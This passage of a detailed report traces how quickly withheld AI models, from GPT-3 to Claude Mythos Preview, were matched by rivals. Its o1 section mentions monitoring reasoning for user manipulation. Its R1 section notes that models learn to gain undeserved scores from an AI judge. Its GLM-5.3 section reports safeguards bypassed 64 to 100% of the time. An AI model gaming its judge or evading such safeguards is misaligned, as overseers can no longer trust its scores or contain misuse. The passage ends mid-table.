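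Even if Cottier's estimates are off by a factor of two or three, withholding the weights probably had a large effect on people who could not train such a model. They could have had GPT-3 in May 2020 but waited at least two years for a substitute. Running a model costs much less than training one. Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM could produce 150 million words a day for $240 of computing. But he thought that the missing weights hardly slowed the companies building new and better models, because they were short of computing power and talent and had little use for somebody else's weights.

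The published insight did little for anyone without millions of dollars, but it may have moved OpenAI's strongest rivals forward by half a year. Toby Shevlane reported that some risk-conscious researchers considered the GPT-3 paper the truly risky release. Publishing the insight while withholding the model made sense if the fear was misuse by people with few resources, but not if it was a race between laboratories, where the insight mattered most.

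Publishing an insight can also lower the cost barrier for everyone else. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula for how a model's error depends on its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training, *T*:

*error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28*

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 2.00. The cheapest model Cottier found with the same error had only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, though two models with the same error can still differ on particular tasks. Training compute is roughly six times *N* times *T*, so this model needs about a third as much as GPT-3. He estimated that the final training run would cost about $300,000 for a developer with its own chips. DeepMind had kept the weights of its own models private, but this paper made a GPT-3 equivalent affordable for many more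 groups.

### Papers held back on purpose

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed their papers. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished GPT-3 seven months before publishing and needed about three of those months to test the model and write the paper, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four months. DeepMind published its Gopher paper 12 months after training the model, so by the same reasoning it held the paper back for about nine. Meta, which wanted to share its model, took four months to publish OPT-175B. If four months is normal, the deliberate delays were closer to three months for GPT-3 and eight for Gopher.

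A senior OpenAI employee confirmed to Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper, partly out of concern about progress towards artificial general intelligence, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving said that DeepMind withheld the code and weights to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier supposes that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

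Cottier believes both delays slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he didn't estimate by how much. OpenAI's four-month delay could have held rivals back by four months at most if they were waiting for proof that scale worked, and by less if they were already convinced. OpenAI also weakened the delay's effect by publishing its paper on scale in January 2020, while GPT-3 was still secret. Anyone who read that paper closely could have started building a similar model, but few seem to have done so.

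Few people outside the field noticed the GPT-3 paper, as OpenAI intended when it played down the results and skipped its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020. Then people with access to OpenAI's online service began posting examples on Twitter, including working computer code that GPT-3 had written, and searches peaked within two weeks. Structured access kept the weights safe, but it also drew far more attention to the model than the paper had. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up efforts to imitate it.

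### Openness as a reaction

Secrecy gave some groups a reason to build open models. EleutherAI started writing its training software in December 2020 because it wanted a GPT-3 that anyone could study. Zhang and colleagues complained that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand these models and reduce their bias and toxicity. BigScience said it was releasing BLOOM because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to such models, and it wanted to change that. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, these groups would have had little reason to spend millions of dollars copying it.

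Withholding GPT-3 therefore prompted others to rebuild it, which shortened the delay, as had happened with GPT-2, but the work took much longer. Two graduates with donated computing could rebuild GPT-2 in a few months, but rebuilding GPT-3 took the resources of a rich company or a state. French research agencies, for example, gave BigScience about €3 million of time on a public supercomputer. Meta's researchers were also cautious about releasing their model. They published their code and a detailed logbook of the training, but limited the largest model to researchers so that people would study its faults before anyone used it commercially.

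Cottier expected this reaction to continue for at least five years. His forecast assumed that some developer would be willing to share its models and able to match the leaders within a year. Meta, the candidate he named, had taken about two years to do so.

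## How quickly were withheld chatbots, image generators, protein models and reasoning models matched?

The wait for a comparable model that anyone could download became much shorter after GPT-3. It was four to seven months for the image, protein and reasoning models below.

The table shows how many days after its announcement each system was matched, except for Claude, where the count starts when Anthropic trained it. If a cell lists two matches, the second is the earliest that people could download and run with few or no restrictions.

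| Case | What the developer withheld | Why | First independent match | Days | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Larger weights, data, training code | Misuse | Grover; OpenGPT-2 | at most 104; about 190 | Grover only wrote news; OpenGPT-2 was close |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights, training code | Misuse, revenue | Gopher; OPT-175B (researchers only) | about 210; about 700 | Gopher was better; OPT-175B was worse in ordinary use |
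| LaMDA, May 2021 | Weights, public access | Safety, errors, reputation | ChatGPT | about 560 | Similar product, no direct comparison |
| First Claude, spring 2022 | The whole model | Fear of speeding up AI progress | ChatGPT | roughly 160–250 | Claude was perhaps still ahead |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Weights, and at first open access | Misuse | Stable Diffusion | 138 | Comparable for many uses |
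| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Code, weights | Revenue; the journal also mentioned biosecurity | HelixFold3 and Chai-1; Boltz-1 | about 120; 195 | Close on average |
| AlphaFold 3 on antibodies | The same | The same | None that is undisputed by 2026 | more than 600 | AlphaFold 3 ahead in most comparisons |
| o1, September 2024 | Method, full reasoning text, weights | Competition, monitoring, user experience | DeepSeek's preview; DeepSeek-R1 | 69; 130 | Level in mathematics, slightly behind in science |
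| Mathematical Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Weights | Mainly commercial | DeepSeekMath-V2 | about 130 | Same medal standard |

Several of these developers withheld their work mainly for business reasons. Their cases are still useful, because a follower's progress depends on what information is missing, not on why it was withheld.

### Chatbots: a rival released first

Google demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. *LaMDA* (2022) describes models with up to 137 billion parameters, trained on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Making the models bigger improved their conversation but did less to prevent harmful advice and factual errors. Google's engineers used ratings from paid workers to train LaMDA to filter its own draft replies, and connected it to a search system, a translator and a calculator. They called the results promising, which suggests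 they did not think the problems were solved. Google also had a reputation for accurate search results to protect.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for waiting. It says the company trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress and thought that even demonstrating a very capable model might do so. For the same reason, Anthropic generally does not publish its research on making models more capable, so outsiders can't tell when, or whether, anyone matched that research.

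OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, Google opened access to Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that Claude was still somewhat ahead, though it gave no scores.

If Anthropic had released Claude in June 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot about five months earlier. Withholding it caused a delay that could last only until another capable company chose to release a chatbot. OpenAI ended the delay, though Google could have done so too.

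Withholding Claude probably did little to slow OpenAI's engineers, who already had GPT-3's successors and their own methods for training models on human feedback. It may have affected investment more. ChatGPT's success persuaded large companies to spend far more on language models, and an earlier Claude might have started that spending in the summer of 2022. Anthropic wanted to avoid this kind of acceleration, but nobody can measure how much of it a less publicized or less polished product would have caused.

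### Images: the precursors were already public

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It worried about fake pictures of real people and about sexual and violent images, so it kept the weights private, filtered the training data and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a good home graphics card.

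OpenAI's controls still worked on DALL-E 2, but Stable Diffusion's safety filter ran on the user's own computer, where the user could remove it. People could then use Stable Diffusion to make the pictures that OpenAI blocked. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release.

Stability AI and its academic partners needed little that OpenAI had withheld. Researchers in Munich had published the main technique they used, latent diffusion, in December 2021. It saves much computing by having the model work on a compressed version of the picture instead of every pixel. LAION, a German non-profit, had published links to billions of captioned images. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, put the cost of training at about $600,000, a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run.

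OpenAI's secrecy therefore probably barely delayed the makers of Stable Diffusion. Members of the public who wanted weights waited 138 days longer than they would have if OpenAI had published its own. Stable Diffusion's quality as a substitute for DALL-E 2 is partly a matter of taste. DALL-E 2 tended to follow complicated descriptions better, but people could retrain Stable Diffusion on a particular face or style, which made it more useful for some purposes, including some harmful ones.

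### AlphaFold 3: a protest, then several rebuilds

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in Nature on 8 May 2024. They had released the code of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but this time they gave only pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a programmer has to turn into working software.

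Scientists could use the model through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not test the model on new drug-like compounds, although predicting how such compounds bind was one of the paper's central claims. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, complained to Nature about this and estimated that turning the pseudocode into software of similar quality would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

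They submitted the letter on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). After more than 500 people had signed it, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The protest probably sped up the release, though DeepMind may already have been considering it.

DeepMind's stated reason for offering AlphaFold 3 only through a website was largely commercial. It wanted to balance researchers' access against its business interests, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, and Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal also considers biosecurity when deciding whether to require code. But GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry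 from researchers* reports that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. Biosecurity is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the secrecy, although the developers may have been assuming access through a website, so their conclusion doesn't show that they thought open weights were safe.

Other groups produced their own models before the promised release. By early September, about four months after the paper, the Chinese company Baidu had described HelixFold3 and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1. Both restricted commercial use. DeepMind published its code on 11 November, 187 days after the paper (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Academics could then request the weights, but companies could not use the model commercially.

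Companies got an unrestricted alternative about a week later. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a model first shared in November 2024, with weights, training code and data that anyone may use for any purpose. The paper reports that the model is about as accurate as the best commercial ones.

They began by rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to its paper. Most of the data was public. They used the same archive of experimentally measured structures as DeepMind, with the same cut-off date, and added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an open rebuild of AlphaFold 2. They trained for 68,000 steps on 128 examples at a time, whereas DeepMind had used nearly 150,000 steps and 256 examples, so their run needed about a quarter as much computing as DeepMind's.

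Wohlwend and colleagues credit some of that saving to their own improvements. For example, they thought one part of the published design performed its operations in an unusual order, and changed it. A follower with only a description must decide whether such an oddity is a mistake in the paper or a trick that matters. The team tested its changes on smaller models because full-sized tests cost too much, so it could not say how much each change helped.

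Reproducing AlphaFold 3 faithfully took far longer than matching it. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University began rebuilding it from the pseudocode in spring 2024, and BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* said to expect the result, OpenFold3, by the end of that year. In November 2025, 18 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, Drug Discovery Online (2025) still described OpenFold3 as a preview and said its developers were aiming for an exact reproduction. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that some differences from the original remained, and that one obstacle was that some of the technical settings had never been specified.

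Baidu and Chai Discovery needed only about four months in total, including training, so the missing code can't have delayed them by more than that. A delay of one to three months seems a reasonable guess. Academics who wanted the weights waited 187 days because DeepMind withheld them, and companies waited 195 days for Boltz-1.

### Where AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

AlphaFold 3's ability to predict how antibodies fit their targets has been much harder for rivals to match. Such predictions are useful because many modern drugs are antibodies, which are immune proteins that attach to a particular target. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and on T-cell receptors, which recognise targets in a similar way. Each model made 100 predictions for each complex, so AlphaFold 3 did not benefit from extra attempts. It generally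 beat both rivals on all three kinds of complex tested.

A separate test, FoldBench, gave a similar result. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 was well ahead of the other models but placed the antibody acceptably in less than half of cases (47.9%). Only 13.4% of its predictions were of high quality.

It is less clear whether Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, has closed the gap with AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts its general accuracy slightly below AlphaFold 3's, but *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that it improved on AlphaFold 3, particularly for antibodies. Small test sets make such disagreements likely. *Beyond AlphaFold 3* uses 112 antibody complexes from FoldBench and adds 88 newer ones. With only the 112 FoldBench complexes,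 a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

Withholding may explain part of this lead. DeepMind's released code can run the model but not train it, and the terms forbid people to train similar models on its predictions, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. But Boltz-1 was also trained with much less computing power, and a longer training run might have helped with the hardest cases. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to train an open model with as much computing power as DeepMind used. The lead now matters mostly to companies, since academics can use AlphaFold 3 itself.

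### o1: what OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), OpenAI revealed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Its graphs showed that o1's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also published a few complete examples of the reasoning.

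OpenAI disclosed enough about o1 for a competent rival to learn that the approach worked, roughly how much it improved results, and that using more computing improved them further. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training questions, how it decided what to reward, or the weights. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the full text of the model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. Monitoring was a safety measure: OpenAI wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. None of this was meant to stop other groups from building reasoning models, but hiding the text did prevent rivals from taking the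 easy route of distilling it.

DeepSeek (2024) announced a preview of its reasoning model 69 days later, on 20 November, and let users read the reasoning in full. It scored 52.5% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released publicly. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek reported that its model beat o1-preview and four others on three of six tests. So it matched o1-preview in mathematics but not on every test.

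On 20 January 2025, day 130, DeepSeek (2025) released the finished model, R1. Anyone could download the weights, use them commercially and train other models on R1's answers.

### How R1 supplied the missing method

The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to produce this kind of reasoning. Guo's team started from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model DeepSeek had already trained, and used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Researchers at DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, before o1 appeared.

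For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program then checks them, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running computer code against a set of tests. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does setting out the reasoning in the required format. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

*advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

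Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so only correctness matters, and four are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +3.9, so a rare correct answer influences training more. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

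An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues also avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because in large training runs the model being trained tends to learn how to get undeserved high scores from the judge.

The first model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during training, without being given worked examples of good reasoning to imitate. Its answers became longer and began to include checks and other approaches, but they mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To fix this, the team trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then on about 800,000 more, and added more reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the 800,000 were reasoning answers that an earlier version of the model had written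 and that had passed a check.

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and probably a little behind in science. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while OpenAI had reported 77.3% for o1 and 73.3% for o1-preview. Small differences mean little, because each company tested its own models and may have allowed them different amounts of thinking.

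OpenAI has not published o1's method, so R1's may differ even though it gets similar results. That hardly mattered to other researchers, who now had a method to follow, a model to study and reasoning text to train on. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models and reported that the larger ones performed as well as OpenAI's o1-mini.

OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek's preview by at most 69 days, and probably much less, since DeepSeek already had the algorithm and may have been working on reasoning before September. OpenAI's announcement may have sped DeepSeek up by showing that the effort was worthwhile. The web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 also included answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose. A university group without such a method of its own had to wait until January for one, about four months longer than if OpenAI had published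 its method in September.

The next advance in mathematics took a similar time to match. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 27 November, anyone could download a DeepSeek model that had reached the same standard, as Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*.

### Why some waits were short

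Part of the explanation is the cost of the step that followers were missing, rather than the cost of the whole system. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Even if every answer had reached the maximum permitted length, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many, though the difference in cost was smaller because writing text costs more per token than reading it. A company that already had a strong language model could therefore add reasoning fairly cheaply, whereas GPT-3's followers mostly had to pay for the whole system.

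Previously published work shortened the delay in every case where a withheld model was matched quickly. Stability AI had latent diffusion and LAION's image collection. Boltz-1's developers had DeepMind's pseudocode, a public archive of structures and OpenFold's data. DeepSeek had its own algorithm. In each case, the original developer had withheld only part of what others needed to match its model, and other people had already published much of the rest.

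A withheld model is also likely to be matched sooner when more capable groups are trying. If each group has a one in 24 chance of succeeding in any month, a single group will take 24 months on average, but the first success among six independent groups will take a little over four. Real groups aren't independent, since they read the same papers and buy the same chips, so the true effect is smaller. Still, at least four groups were rebuilding AlphaFold 3 within months of its publication, and even if most of them had failed or given up, the public would probably not have waited much longer.

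When a group matches a withheld model, the public gets the weights only if that group is willing to share them. Most early builders of GPT-3-like models were not, whereas Stability AI, DeepSeek and the makers of Boltz-1 all intended to publish from the start. That difference in policy may explain as much of the change since GPT-3 as cheaper computing does.

Followers also catch up faster when they can easily tell whether they have succeeded. DeepSeek could check millions of mathematical answers automatically and use the results for training. Researchers predicting antibody binding have far fewer measured examples to learn from, and each new one takes laboratory work. That may be one reason AlphaFold 3's lead on antibodies has lasted much longer than o1's lead in mathematics.

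## How long did the restricted Claude Mythos Preview stay ahead?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model defensively (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, or working attacks on software weaknesses, without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the company in September, explained in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had expected many other models to gain this ability and had wanted defenders to have a head start before criminals got hold of such a model.

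The head of Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, forecast that rivals would have similar models in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check the early end of that forecast, though the answer depends on which test is used and which rival is compared.

### Who could use it, and when

About 40 companies had access at first. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI names Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business among the participants, and says that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview.

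On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Claude Fable 5 was a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). So ordinary customers got most of the new model's abilities, but not unrestricted help with hacking. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI still required organisations to register before using the models best at building exploits, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

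On 12 June, three days after the general release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this and similar steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

On 16 June, four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order can't have produced GLM-5.2, since nobody trains such a model in four days, and there is no evidence that Z.ai released it earlier because of the order. GLM-5.2 didn't replace what Anthropic had withdrawn, because CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of a Claude model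 from February. The order took a product away from its users for 19 days, but rivals could still train their own models, and it could have slowed them only by cutting off their access to Anthropic's models.

A commentator at Lawfare considered such measures hopeless and wanted governments to spend less effort on export bans and mandatory guardrails, and to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer.

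### How large was the lead?

The first comparisons suggested that Mythos Preview had hardly any lead. On 30 April AISI reported on a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported these results and said that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

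Ten runs are too few to distinguish between two successes and three. A bigger problem with the comparison, which Epoch AI later cleared up, was that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy that Anthropic had saved during development. This checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants in April was stronger.

AISI published results for the newer version in May. That version completed The Last Ones in six runs out of ten and a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No other model had completed Cooling Tower. These numbers are small, and if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would have produced a gap as large as six to two in Mythos Preview's favour about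 one time in 12. But the Cooling Tower results and larger tests also suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead.

Saturated tests also made the difference hard to see. A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so a better model can't score much higher. The maximum is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. CyberGym, for example, asks models to reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses from written descriptions. Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspects that the real maximum is lower. Mythos Preview already scored near the maximum on CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 was not far below.

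Newer tests left more room for higher scores. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 real weaknesses, but its developers think that only 60 to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore counted 65%, or about 584 weaknesses, as a perfect score, so a model that succeeds on 292 gets 50% instead of 33%. It combined about 15 tests, corrected in this way where necessary, into a single index of hacking ability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

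On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, meaning that if progress had continued at its earlier pace, the best model would have reached its score in early November instead of early April. This figure does not measure how long others would take to catch up. GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, scored what the trend would have reached in about late July, so the gap between the two models was equal to roughly three and a half months of ordinary progress. Because the intervals overlap, the gap could have been much smaller, or two or three times as large.

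Other American developers were further behind. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero, although Gemini 3 Pro was an older model.

Mythos Preview's lead is much less clear in finding weaknesses, which an attacker must do first, than in building exploits. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding weaknesses in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Glasswing participants found a great many weaknesses, but they also spent far more money looking. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview reported one minor weakness and four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it searched better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE, which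 sells a competing service, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a weakness in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Even so, Mythos Preview may have had almost no lead in finding weaknesses from the start, except that several participants noticed fewer false alarms.

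OpenAI had also improved its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber by 23 June, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. If so, OpenAI had caught up within 77 days. The claim is hard to assess without knowing which benchmarks Axios meant, because CyberGym, one of the benchmarks with a published score for GPT-5.5-Cyber, is nearly saturated.

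### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The open models AISI had tested were only catching up with closed models from before that jump.

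The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, puts it far behind the top American models. Much of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, which scores models on how far they get in exploiting 41 real weaknesses in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 reached the highest level on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on 20 on average.

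On The Last Ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish the exercise. 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, Moonshot had a model that could occasionally do it too. By then four publicly released closed models could also finish it, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten, though some of the four may have been Anthropic's own.

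The Last Ones had become too easy to measure what the most capable models could do. It was also never a realistic test of attacking a well-protected company, because the network has no defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately made sure the attack could be completed.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. This resembled Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview on a smaller scale, but Z.ai intended to release the weights from the start. It then did so under a licence that lets anyone use and change them,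 and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this work by letting it practise in controlled environments. Hacking, like mathematics, suits this kind of training because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence, because CyberGym is nearly saturated and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. On ExploitBench, where scores are further from the maximum, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78, according to a copy of Z.ai's table published by EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4, so Z.ai had more than doubled its score in two months but was still well short of Anthropic's.

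Independent testers and competitors then produced assessments that are hard to reconcile. On 17 September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but that finding doesn't show how close it was to Mythos Preview. Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The trade press concluded that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in these tests, as in Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

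Epoch AI disagreed. Its *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index but only matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement, as is usual for such comparisons, gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Irregular's results also suggest a gap. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models.

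The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit, clearly behind at others, and behind at long, multi-stage attacks. Training on one type of task would produce that pattern. Anthropic's test may have resembled the tasks GLM-5.3 was trained on, whereas Epoch AI's index averages many different tests.

Anthropic also had reasons to emphasise how dangerous a competitor's free model was. Fasano and colleagues spent much of their analysis on safeguards, reporting that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never bypassed Claude's. But Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos Preview as a way to gain time, so it had little reason to announce that the time was over. Its figure deserves some weight, but a near-tie on one test does not show that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview.

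By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco's summary of an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Attackers rarely announce which model they use, so the lack of attributions is some evidence against a catastrophe but little evidence about ordinary crime.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest match was Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company announced on 24 October. Maier (2026) concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model used the same base as Kimi K3 and differed mainly in its later training, which included far more reinforcement learning. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set.

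Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at building exploits before publishing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore published the model's weights but withheld a small part of its ability.

AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, all harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level. The detailed scores come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

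| AISI's exercise | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small network with basic protection | completed 3 of 10 runs; step 20 of 23 on average | completed 2 of 10 runs; step 19 of 23 on average |
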